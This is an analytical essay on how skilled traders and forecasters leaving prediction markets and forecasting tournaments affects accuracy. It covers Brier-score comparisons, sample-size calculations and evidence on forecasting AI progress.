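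The largest gap between bookmakers in either column is less than 2% of their advantage over a forecaster who always gives each outcome a one-third chance. William Hill did slightly better than Pinnacle on both measures, and Interwetten did slightly worse. The researchers didn't test whether these differences were due to chance, and the bookmakers may not all have priced the same matches. The results fit the idea that restricting winning customers reduces a bookmaker's accuracy only a little, but the scores could also be similar because each bookmaker has its own good statistical model.

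Pinnacle's odds do need less correction. Most bookmakers offer worse value on unlikely outcomes, so simply removing the margin makes outsiders look too likely to win. In a match with odds of 1.25, 5.88 and 12.50, that method gives the outsider a 7.6% chance. The corrections that Goto and colleagues fitted for each bookmaker lower this to about 6.8% if the odds come from Pinnacle and 5.7% if they come from Interwetten.

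*Efficient Market Dynamics* (2024) summarizes earlier research on odds from Ladbrokes, William Hill and Betfair, which found that exchange prices reflected information better than bookmakers' odds. It also cites work that found exchange prices were slow to fully reflect new information, so accepting all customers doesn't guarantee that prices correct quickly.

The 2024 US presidential election allows a comparison outside sport. For the last month of the campaign, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* gives daily Brier scores of 0.166 for Polymarket, 0.176 for Betfair and 0.179 for a consensus of about two dozen British bookmakers. These scores are weak evidence of skill because Donald Trump won, so any forecaster who gave him a higher chance scored better. Across 56 state and district contests, the bookmakers were slightly less accurate than Polymarket (0.047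 against 0.040), but more accurate than one of the two polling models that covered the states and about level with the other.

PredictIt, which capped traders at $850 per contract, did worse in the national race, with a score of 0.219. It gave Trump an average chance of 53%, compared with 57% to 60% on the markets without such a cap. Anyone on PredictIt could see those higher prices. But while a bookmaker can copy a rival's odds, PredictIt's price changes only when its traders buy or sell, and the cap limited how much they could bet to close the gap.

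### Whether an AI forecast has a better market to copy

Most AI questions have no equivalent of Pinnacle, a bookmaker that lets winning customers keep betting. Polymarket and Kalshi ban insiders, and Manifold pays only in play money. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom (2026)* places technology launches among Polymarket's many small, specialized markets, alongside celebrity events and internet jokes. A site that copies Polymarket's price on a model release may therefore be copying the bets of a few dozen traders.

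Company valuations are an exception. Anthropic's shares now trade on the stock market, so forecasters can start from the share price when predicting the company's value next month, as Manifold's market already did with a futures contract. The share price doesn't show when the next Claude model will come out or how it will score on a benchmark.

People shut out of an AI market also have fewer other places to use their information than restricted sports bettors do. A football expert whom William Hill limits can still bet with Pinnacle, and William Hill can benefit from the effect on Pinnacle's odds. An OpenAI employee who may not bet on confidential information can't lawfully use it on another exchange either. American analysts shut out of Polymarket are better off, since Kalshi may list the same question and traders with access to both can carry the information from Kalshi to Polymarket.

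The US House elections of 2024 may be a closer guide to small AI markets than football is. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the vote, and they attracted only $236,000 in total. Their Brier score was 0.241, worse than the 0.192 of the statistical model from the polling website FiveThirtyEight. Copying Polymarket would not have helped, because it did slightly worse than Kalshi on the 16 districts that both covered. Six days of trading are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that an operator with no deep market to copy should also compare its price with a simple model, such as one based on the time between a laboratory's past releases.

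An operator whose question appears on several venues can find out which one leads. The steps are:

1. Record the midpoint on each venue every hour, after checking that the contracts have the same deadline and rules.
2. Find the hours in which venue A moved by at least three percentage points while venue B stayed still, and measure how far B moved in the same direction over the next day.
3. Repeat with the venues swapped.
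4. Leave out moves that followed a public announcement, because both venues may be reacting to it at different speeds.

If market B's prices usually follow market A's, and A's don't respond to B's, then B's accuracy depends on who trades in A. B's operator should therefore worry when a skilled trader leaves A, even if nobody has left B. Anyone averaging the two prices should also count them as little more than one forecast.

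Operators can also use the closing line test. On a question that won't settle for five years, they can compare each trader's purchase price with the market price a month later. In a tournament, they can check whether the community prediction later moves towards a member's forecast. Both tests identify promising forecasters years before the outcome is known, but they depend on enough informed people remaining to move the later price or community prediction towards the truth. In a thin market, a trader can also pass, by accident or on purpose, by buying enough to raise the later price. The operator should therefore exclude price changes caused by the trader's own orders.

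## Measuring the loss of accuracy in a prediction market

An operator who knows that skilled traders have left still has to find out whether the price has become less accurate and whether their departure is the reason. A Brier score alone can't establish either, because it also depends on how hard the events are to predict. For example, the average error of Kalshi's markets on US inflation fell from 0.131 percentage points in 2022 to 0.074 in 2025, according to *Minimum Viable Liquidity*, an analysis by a trader who worked for Kalshi's in-house market maker. But inflation also became steadier over those years, so the forecasts would probably have improved even if the traders had learned nothing.

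### Comparing the market with an outside forecast

The remedy is to score a second forecast of the same questions, recorded at the same moment. It can come from a tournament, a statistical model or another exchange, provided that it doesn't copy the market's price. Hard questions raise both Brier scores, so the gap between them is a fairer measure of what the market adds. Suppose an operator finds these averages before and after a group of traders leaves:

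| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Market's Brier score | 0.160 | 0.150 |
| Outside forecast's Brier score | 0.190 | 0.155 |
| Market's advantage | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| Advantage in similar markets that the departed traders never used | 0.030 | 0.020 |

The market's own score improved, but only because the questions became easier. Its advantage over the outside forecaster shrank by 0.025. The advantage also shrank by 0.010 in markets that the departed traders had never used, perhaps because the outside forecaster got better. Subtracting that 0.010 gives an estimated effect of 0.015 for the departures. If the outside forecast comes from a model, the operator should use the same version throughout, since an upgrade would look like a loss of accuracy in the market.

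The operator also has to choose when to read the price. The last price before settlement often reflects the announcement itself, so *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a study of Manifold markets, also recorded prices at fixed times, such as one day after a market opened and one week before it closed. Counting back from the close can mislead on contracts with a deadline, because they close early if the event happens. In a 30-day contract on whether a laboratory will release a model, a week before the close is day 3 if the model is released on day 10, but day 23 if it is never released. The operator can avoid this by counting from the opening, or by counting back from the deadline and using every contract still open at that time.

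Questions should also match in subject and in time to settlement, because the same price can imply different probabilities. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* measured this on Kalshi by fitting the formula

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

to trades in each subject and period. When a is near zero, a slope b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. Setting a to zero, the paper's slopes imply these probabilities for a contract priced at 70 cents:

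| Subject | 1–2 days before settlement | 1 week to 1 month before | More than 1 month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 71% | 74% | 81% |
| Crypto | 74% | 72% | 76% |
| Weather | 69% | 73% | 76% |
| Finance | 67% | 77% | 73% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 72% | 69% |

If an exchange replaced its short-term weather questions with political questions a month ahead, its calibration would get worse even if no traders left. Pricing an event at 70% when its true chance is 83% adds 0.13², or about 0.017, to the expected Brier score. The table has no row for AI, and small differences in it deserve little weight because the paper estimates that about half of the variation in slopes is noise.

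An exchange may list the same model release with five deadlines, but a single date settles all five. *Whether Is Not When* treats such a set as one forecast with two parts, whether the event will happen and when. A week before the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 20% chance of a strike by that date and 75% by the end of the year. Their forecast was therefore 75% that a strike would happen and 20/75, or 27%, that it would come by 28 February if it came at all. The base-2 logarithms of these probabilities, where 0 is a perfect score, are −0.42 for whether and −1.91 for when, so most of the error was about timing. Across 282 such sets of geopolitical contracts, only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. The two parts need separate scores because, if insiders left an AI market, its prices might still forecast well whether a model will appear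 but lose the little information they contained about the date.

The share of markets on the right side of 50% is a poor substitute for these measures. About 74% of Polymarket's settled Yes/No markets ended in No, so an exchange where every Yes price stayed below 50% would be right about three-quarters of the time. One day ahead, Polymarket prices pointed to the right outcome for all 51 central-bank decisions in the study, which were scheduled in advance, but for only 56% of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen.

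### Why deleting a trader's trades doesn't show what the price would have been

Other people trade in response to the prices they see, so they would have traded differently without the skilled accounts. Deleting the skilled accounts' trades from Polymarket's public records, recomputing the price and scoring the result therefore doesn't reliably show how accurate the market would have been without those accounts.

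In an LMSR, the log-odds of the price equal the net number of Yes contracts sold divided by b. Suppose b is 100 and the price opens at 50%. Dana, a skilled trader, buys 85 Yes contracts and moves the price to 70%. Eli then buys 25 more and moves it to 75%. Deleting Dana's purchase leaves 25 contracts and a recomputed price of 56%, so Dana appears to have contributed 19 percentage points.

If Eli independently estimated the chance at 75%, he would have bought 110 contracts even without Dana in the market, and the price would still have reached 75%. If Eli was copying Dana, he would have bought nothing, and the price would have stayed at 50%. The recomputed price of 56% is wrong in both cases, and the trading record is the same in both.

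Deleting trades is an even less reliable shortcut on an order book. Deleting a purchase leaves someone's offer to sell unfilled, and the next buyer might have taken that offer at a lower price than they actually paid. Market makers might also have posted different quotes. Deleting trades can still help an operator decide which accounts to study, but measuring the effect of their departure requires a change in who could trade that was unrelated to how hard the questions were.

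### How many questions the comparison needs

Whether an event happens is partly luck, so a worse forecast often gets a better score on a few questions. The number of questions needed to tell a real difference from luck is roughly

questions = 7.85 × SD² ÷ difference²

The difference is the average gap between two Brier scores on the same question, and SD is the standard deviation of that gap. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a difference of 0.01 and an SD of 0.10, the formula gives 785 questions.

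Those two values would arise if, on questions with a true chance of 50%, the outside forecast were always 50% and the market were always off by 10 percentage points. The market's expected Brier score would then be worse by 0.10², or 0.01, and the standard deviation of the gap between the two scores would be 0.10. The table repeats the calculation for other errors.

| Market's error on each question | Loss in Brier score | Questions to show that the market is worse | Questions in each period to show that it became worse |
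|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 3,140 | 6,280 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 785 | 1,570 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 196 | 392 |
| 30 points | 0.09 | 87 | 174 |

The last column applies to a departure, because luck affects the results both before and after it. If the gap varies as much before as after, each period needs twice as many questions as it would if luck affected only one. An operator with a long record from before the departure can get closer to the smaller number.

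AI markets fall far short of these numbers. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) counted 4,308 Polymarket technology markets with at least one trade between November 2022 and March 2026. These belonged to only 1,016 events, or about 25 a month, and AI is only part of the technology category. Even if all of them concerned AI, collecting 1,570 events would take more than five years on each side of the departure. Comparing the six months before with the six months after would give about 150 events in each period, enough to reliably detect only an error of about 32 percentage points. Polymarket has grown quickly, so its current rate is probably higher, but an operator who finds no significant loss after six months has learned very little about whether accuracy fell.

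Counting markets instead of events would hide this shortage and can reverse a result. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that Polymarket purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% when they weighted all contracts equally, but gained 4.1% when they weighted all events equally.

Scoring both forecasts against a later price instead of the outcome, an idea borrowed from the closing line test, can reduce the number of questions needed. An event with a 50% chance must end at 0 or 1, which is 50 points away, but its price might typically move only 20 points in a week. If so, the gap between the two scores varies only two-fifths as much, and the number of questions needed falls from 785 to about 126. As with the closing line test, the later price is a fair standard only if enough informed traders remain to correct it.

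### Whether busier markets are more accurate

Several studies suggest that trading volume, which operators can see immediately, would be a poor warning sign of lost accuracy. The analysis of Kalshi's inflation markets covers 149 sets of contracts between June 2021 and January 2026, with volumes from 7 contracts to more than 11 million. For each set, the author fitted a normal distribution to the prices at different inflation thresholds and took its mean as the forecast. Volume explained 0.8% of the variation in the size of the forecast errors.

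In 2022, some releases of the headline inflation figure attracted as many as 480,000 contracts. Most casual traders left after losing money to a few people who had built detailed models. By mid-2024 some releases drew only 12,000 contracts, but perhaps five to ten modellers kept trading against each other and the forecasts stayed accurate. The market therefore stayed accurate without most of its casual traders, but this doesn't show what would have happened if the modellers had left.

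The statistical result is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the change in error associated with a tenfold rise in volume runs from a one-third decrease to a 12% increase. The author also dropped 28 of 177 sets because they had too few thresholds on one side of the actual figure, and the dropped sets may include some of the worst forecasts.

Political contracts show a similar pattern. Andrew Hall's *Building the truth machine* describes an analysis by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 contracts on the 2024 election, which found that markets with more trading were not more accurate after controlling for the type of event. PredictIt, which capped each trader's stake, predicted 93% of outcomes correctly, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket. The exchanges listed different contracts, so these percentages are a poor way to rank them. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives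 in Political Prediction Markets* compares PredictIt and Kalshi on the same contests and days. PredictIt's Brier score was 0.193 in Georgia and Wisconsin, slightly worse than Kalshi's 0.182, and the two scored almost the same on two Senate races.

Older evidence comes from TradeSports, an exchange for sports and financial contracts. In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, Tetlock (2008) found that easier trading did not bring prices closer to the outcomes and sometimes left them further away. He suggests that people who post limit orders underestimate what others know, so their orders absorb informed trades and slow the price's response to news.

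*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) examined 1,019 settled markets and found no link between the number of trades and the Brier score. Markets with wider spreads had lower errors, by about 0.04 for each extra cent of spread. The paper suggests that small, costly markets attract specialists and put off casual traders. But some of those markets may have been easier to forecast. A contract that stays at 3 cents or 97 cents usually gets a good Brier score, and the analysis adjusts for average price in a way that can't treat both extremes as easy.

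The 2024 election shows the opposite pattern. The table compares Kalshi with the best-scoring poll-based model in each group of contests:

| Contests | Traded on Kalshi | Kalshi's Brier score | Best poll-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.241 |
| Presidency, states and districts | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.046 |
| Senate, 19 races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
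| Control of the House | $424,000 | 0.264 | 0.233 |
| House, 24 districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 |

Kalshi's prices were less accurate than FiveThirtyEight's district forecasts only in the two groups with the least money. Betting on those forecasts against Kalshi's prices would have earned 58 cents per dollar staked, but six days of trading in one election is weak evidence.

*The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, by Alasdair Brown and Fuyu Yang, comes closer to an experiment. It examines betting on the Queen's Club tennis tournament on the Betfair exchange from 2008 to 2013. In even years the tournament overlapped with a World Cup or European Championship in football, which drew bettors away but shouldn't have made tennis harder to predict. Before matches, trades were 18% less frequent in those years and the average gap between price and result was 13% larger. During matches, trades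 were 15% less frequent and the gap was 16% larger.

Thirteen million price observations support this result, but they come from only 271 matches. The study found no significant difference in the players' rankings between odd and even years, but without an outside forecast it couldn't rule out that the matches in even years were closer. It also treated the two players in each match as separate observations, although one player's price error largely mirrors the other's. The true uncertainty is therefore probably about 1.4 times the reported figure, which would make the result for prices before matches statistically insignificant. By one measure, prices were better calibrated in the years with fewer bettors, although they were worse at separating winners from losers.

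Brown and Yang couldn't tell whether the missing bettors were informed, but *When are prediction market prices most informative?* (2018), by Brown, James Reade and Leighton Vaughan Williams, uses data that identify individual traders. It covers 952,141 trades by 8,236 people on US elections on Intrade, a now-closed exchange. When the polling firm Gallup released a poll, trading rose by about 1,000 contracts in the next hour, but prices became less accurate, moving too close to 50%. In the second hour, more experienced traders arrived and part of the error disappeared. Accuracy fell as volume rose because the mix of traders had changed. The trades concern only a few elections, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

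Manifold users can open markets on their own goals, such as finishing a thesis draft by Friday, which makes the informed person easy to identify. Chen and colleagues studied 6,150 of these markets. Final prices averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the markets settled Yes, an overstatement of 4.4 points, compared with 0.9 points for markets about outside events. The Brier score was also worse, at 0.105 against 0.049. The personal markets were smaller, but controlling for number of traders, volume, duration and year reduced the difference in overstatement only from 3.5 points to 2.5.

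In markets on personal goals, the person pursuing the goal supplied 38% of the total price movement towards the right answer, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on outside events. Nearly half of that 38% came in the final day. Strangers could see the person's plan but knew little about their progress. A statistical correction for optimism improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, because the prices mostly lacked information about who would succeed. The comparison group, which includes technology releases, was nearly calibrated as a whole, so the study provides no evidence that AI release markets are too optimistic.

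These results are consistent with each other if accuracy depends, as Grossman and Stiglitz argued, on whether informed people can recover the cost of their research. *Minimum Viable Liquidity* gives the rule of thumb that a trader must be able to bet at least the cost of the research divided by the mispricing before their trades correct the price. If studying a House district costs $500 and the price is off by 10 cents, the trader must be able to bet about $5,000. Kalshi's 24 House markets averaged less than $10,000 each in total trading, so few people could have recovered that cost. An inflation model costs a lot to build but little to update each month, so a small market can be enough to keep modellers trading.

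By this reasoning, forecasts on a repeating AI question, such as which company will lead a leaderboard at the end of each month, can probably stay accurate when volume falls, as long as the people who track it keep trading. A one-off question about a laboratory's next product is more like a House district, because each one needs new research. In both cases, the operator should count the traders with good records who are still active instead of watching total volume.

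### Looking for an experiment in AI markets

The best evidence would come from a fee, ban or block that removed skilled traders from some markets and left similar markets alone. Polymarket's introduction of fees in 2026 tells us little about losing skilled traders. It began charging people who accept waiting offers on crypto in January, some sports in February, and politics and most other subjects in March. *Polymarket-v1 Database* found that spreads widened by about 0.8 cents and that trading became more one-sided, as it would if casual traders had left and informed ones had stayed. But trading was already becoming more one-sided before the fees began, and according to the paper, its standard errors are probably too small. It also didn't measure whether forecast errors changed.

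The fee reached most remaining subjects in March 2026, the same month that Polymarket and Kalshi announced their insider-trading measures, so comparing AI markets before and after March would combine the effects of both changes. The effect of India's block on 21 May 2026 is easier to isolate, although the block shut out both skilled and casual traders.

There appears to be no published study of forecast errors before and after an event that selectively removed skilled traders, whether in AI markets or elsewhere. Nor does there appear to be a published accuracy record for AI markets alone. *Polymarket-v1 Database* groups AI with weather, space and medicine, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's technology category covers much more than AI. An operator who wants an answer could use the Indian block as follows:

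1. Before looking at any scores, list the accounts that stopped trading around 21 May and fix the times at which to read prices.
2. Use earlier markets to find the kinds of question on which those accounts had improved the price. Treat those kinds as exposed and the rest as unexposed.
3. Calculate the market's advantage over an unchanged outside forecast for both groups, before and after the block.
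4. Estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole events at random from the data, so that five deadlines on one release always stay together.
5. Repeat the analysis with a false date, such as 21 February, using only earlier data. If it shows a similar loss, something other than the block is probably responsible.

A study should report its result with a range of uncertainty. An estimated change in accuracy between a gain of 0.02 and a loss of 0.06 would not be statistically significant, but the market could still have become 20 points less accurate on every even-odds question.

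## Measuring the loss of accuracy in a forecasting tournament

A tournament combines its members' forecasts into an average or a median, so the harm from a departure depends on how much that person's forecasts differed from everyone else's and how much weight they had. In a prediction market, by contrast, one well-informed trader with enough money can correct the price. The loss of accuracy is easier to measure in a tournament, because the platform can recalculate the combined forecast without the people who left.

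### How many independent forecasters a group is worth

Averaging improves forecasts because people's errors partly cancel. Errors that people share, such as those from reading the same mistaken news story, don't cancel. Suppose each of N forecasters has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N. For independent forecasters it would be σ² ÷ N, so the group is as accurate as this many independent people:

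effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.3, fifty people count as 3.2 independent forecasters, and ten count as 2.7. However many people join, the number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here. The last column below assumes that each person is typically wrong by 15 percentage points.

| Forecasters | ρ | Effective number | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 8.4 points |
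| 45 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 8.4 points |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 9.1 points |
| 45 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 11.7 points |

Losing five typical members out of 50 therefore barely reduces accuracy. But if the five had independent knowledge and their departure raises ρ to 0.6, the remaining 45 are equivalent to only 1.6 independent forecasters, and the expected Brier score gets worse by about 0.007.

Removing five people can't raise ρ from 0.3 to 0.6 by itself. If the other 45 had always had a correlation of 0.6 with each other and the five had been independent of everyone, the original 50 would have counted as 2.0 independent forecasters, not 3.2. A fall from 3.2 to 1.6 means that the forecasts of those who stayed have also become more correlated, perhaps because the five used to post their own research and everyone now relies on the same article.

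A simple average also wastes much of what independent people know. In the case where the 50 count as 2.0, the best possible weights would give each of the five about 15% of the total, and the group would count as 6.6. Without the five, the group counts as 1.6 under either method, so a tournament that uses its experts well loses more when they leave.

A median, which Metaculus uses, gives a small group even less influence than a mean does. Suppose 45 members give forecasts spread evenly from 10% to 50%, and five better-informed members say 90%. The mean is 36% and the median is 32%. If the five leave, both fall to 30%. An operator watching the median would see it drop only two points after losing all the better-informed members.

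The correlation between forecasters' errors, ρ, is hard to measure directly. Subtracting the outcome from each forecast makes the errors look more alike than they are, because an unlikely event makes everyone wrong at once. Disagreement is easier to track, because a platform can calculate the variance of members' forecasts every day without waiting for outcomes. For a simple average, the members' average Brier score equals the Brier score of their combined forecast plus the variance of their forecasts around it. If members score 0.20 on average and the variance is 0.04, the combined forecast scores 0.16. If the variance falls to 0.02 and the members' average stays at 0.20, the combined forecast scores 0.18. A fall in variance after several departures is therefore a warning, although members may also agree more because the news has made the answer clearer.

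### What a larger crowd adds

The formula implies that the first ten or so forecasters matter much more than the next hundred. Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, by Charles Dillon, tests this on 626 yes/no questions that lasted less than a year. Dillon used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life. Each doubling in the number of forecasters was associated with a 0.012 lower (better) Brier score, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 0.026 improvement to a 0.002 worsening. Questions that attract more forecasters may also be easier.

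To reduce that problem, Dillon followed 163 questions as they gained members:

| Forecasters so far | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.197 |
| 16 | 0.193 |
| 32 | 0.179 |

The score improved by 0.039 as the number of forecasters rose from two to eight, and by 0.018 as it rose from eight to 32. The later gain was almost half the earlier one, whereas the formula with ρ at 0.3 predicts only a quarter. Some of the later gain probably came from news that arrived while people were joining. Dillon concluded that a forecast from ten people deserves nearly as much confidence as one from 30.

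Latecomers didn't seem to be simply copying the median. Copying would have narrowed the range of forecasts, but the middle half spanned 22 percentage points when a question had four forecasters and 21 points when it had 32.

### Recalculating the forecast without some members

These head counts treat members as interchangeable. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, by a Metaculus employee, comes closer to testing what happens when skilled forecasters leave. For each of 1,033 yes/no questions with at least 50 forecasters, the author ranked members by their earlier performance and recalculated the community prediction without the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 in turn.

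The community prediction was less accurate without the top members in every comparison, and it got worse as more of them were removed. The best five members alone did worse than all the others combined. Groups of the best 20 or more beat the others on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but not on questions with more. Losing the best 20 is therefore likely to matter most on questions with a few dozen forecasters, and many AI questions may be that small.

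Removing the lowest-ranked members also made the forecast slightly worse. This isn't good evidence that poor forecasters help, because newcomers start with a low ranking and the test may have removed them instead.

Deleting the best members' forecasts probably understates what they contribute. Other members can move towards the community prediction once Metaculus reveals it, so the remaining forecasts still reflect some of the best members' influence. Deleting trades from a market has the same problem, but a tournament can avoid it by hiding the combined forecast until everyone has answered.

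*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) measures each person's contribution by calculating the crowd's score with and without them on each question they answered, then averaging the differences. The crowd's score on a question can range from 0 to 100, and a forecast of 50% on a yes/no question earns 75.

Suppose nine people say 40%, a tenth says 80%, and the event happens. The average is 44% with the tenth person and 40% without, so the crowd scores 68.6 instead of 64, and the tenth person's contribution is the difference, 4.6. On another question, all ten say 90% and the event happens. Everyone scores 99, but nobody contributes anything, because removing any one of them wouldn't change the average. People score well on this measure by being right when the crowd is wrong, so it's a better guide than individual accuracy to whose departure matters.

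Budescu and Chen tested contribution weighting on volunteers who had forecast current events on a public website. They kept only the people with positive contributions and weighted them by the size of those contributions. The combined forecast was more accurate than a simple average or an average weighted by each person's past scores. Chen adds in the slides *Contribution weighted model* that the method works best when the crowd contains expertise, for example because its members have had training or work in teams.

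Removing people one at a time can hide the importance of a group. Suppose 20 members forecast 30% and 25 forecast 70%. The median is 70%, and it stays there if any one member leaves, so each member's measured contribution is zero. If six of the 25 leave together, the median drops to 30%. An operator who has lost several people should therefore remove all their forecasts at once when measuring the effect.

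### How much a small skilled group is worth

The best evidence on skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2015. Each season the project invited the top 2% of its forecasters into a separate group of "superforecasters". *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared superforecasters with the project's other members on 136 questions in the final season. In both groups, some forecasters traded in a play-money market, while others worked in teams and submitted probabilities.

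| | Market | Teams submitting probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |
| Other members | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |

These Brier scores add up the squared errors on every possible answer, so someone who always answers 50% on yes/no questions scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. Superforecasters did about 21% better than groups three times as large, while the difference between the two systems could have been due to chance. The superforecasters' whole advantage came from distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. They were no better calibrated, which is evidence that their departure would not show up on a calibration chart.

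Atanasov and colleagues also tested smaller groups. The simple average of all ten superforecaster teams scored 0.166. When they drew two of those teams at random (24 to 28 people), the average score was 0.176. The same method applied to more than 300 other members scored 0.228. Losing four-fifths of the superforecasters at random would have worsened the score by 0.010, and losing all of them by about 0.062. Wilson (2026) reports a similar result for bots in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, where a team of the ten best did far better than a team of all 274.

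These results seem to contradict the Metaculus analysis, in which the top five or ten members often did worse than the crowd, but the two groups worked differently. The project actively managed its superforecasters, who shared information in teams, could attend workshops, answered over 70% of the questions on average and made more than five forecasts per question. The top Metaculus members just happened to answer the same question. So part of what a tournament loses when its best people leave is their effort and their exchange of information, which an operator can't see in their past scores.

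The project also weighted accurate members much more heavily. In the ordinary teams, the most accurate person had about 16 times the weight of the median member, so losing that person would have been like losing 16 median members.

In a separate experiment in the third season, researchers randomly assigned more than 1,300 forecasters to one of two play-money markets covering the same 147 questions. One market used an order book and the other used an automatic market maker (LMSR). The LMSR market was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.211 against 0.245 for the order book. The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and soon after questions opened, when there were few offers to trade against, but it had nearly caught up by the time questions closed. The link with the number of traders was weak, and the experiment varied the market's design, not its size. Still, the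 results suggest that organizers who expect to lose forecasters from a play-money tournament should use an automatic market maker.

The experiment's reported statistics imply that the gap between the two markets' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.18 per question. By the formula for comparing two forecasts, reliably detecting a difference of 0.034 would take about 220 questions. An operator can reach that number sooner by recalculating old forecasts without the members who left, using every question those members answered.

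Tournaments are better than markets at showing who is skilled. Among ordinary members who took part in consecutive seasons, the correlation between one season's ranking and the next was 0.38 for those who submitted probabilities and 0.20 for market traders, whose profits can depend on one large bet. Tests can help a little in identifying skilled members who have no record yet. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence measured before a tournament consistently predicted accuracy in it.

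### Who counts as skilled on AI questions

The Good Judgment Project's questions were about geopolitics, economics and public health, so its superforecasters had no record on AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity, including AI. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to what happened in AI.

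| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

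The specialists forecast all four outcomes more accurately, but both groups thought the olympiad result unlikely. The four outcomes are also little more than one piece of evidence, because they all resulted from AI improving faster than people expected. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Typical members of both groups were no more accurate than a simple continuation of the current trend.

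The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In 2025, panel member Benjamin Todd forecast that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd judges that superforecasters underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd also made large errors, such as giving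 a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

The gap between experts and superforecasters has since narrowed. In a survey from April and May 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups rated on a ten-point scale how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Over nine months, superforecasters had raised their average rating by 0.39 points and experts by 0.20. Superforecasters now expect AI to reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts do.

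Both groups still underestimated the pace of progress in that survey. They forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organization METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

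The forecasters most worth keeping may be people who follow AI benchmarks closely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, who predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025 about a year ahead. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research tasks, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualized revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion, so knowing the benchmarks evidently didn't help much with predicting revenue. The participants volunteered through an AI newsletter and social media, so credentials such as a professorship or superforecaster title would not have identified them.

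### Whether losing specialists or generalists does more harm

On the four AI outcomes from 2022, losing the specialists would have made a tournament's forecasts less accurate. Averaging the two groups' probabilities would have given the outcomes about 17%, for a squared error of 0.69. Without the specialists, the error would have risen to 0.82, and without the superforecasters it would have fallen to 0.57. But this is only one course of events, and the superforecasters would have scored better if AI progress had stalled.

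The rest of the evidence supports generalists. They matched specialists across the 38 questions, and AI questions about regulation, lawsuits or company finances resemble the questions on which superforecasters earned their records. Generalists have also revised their views on AI faster over the past year, which matters more now than their 2022 views.

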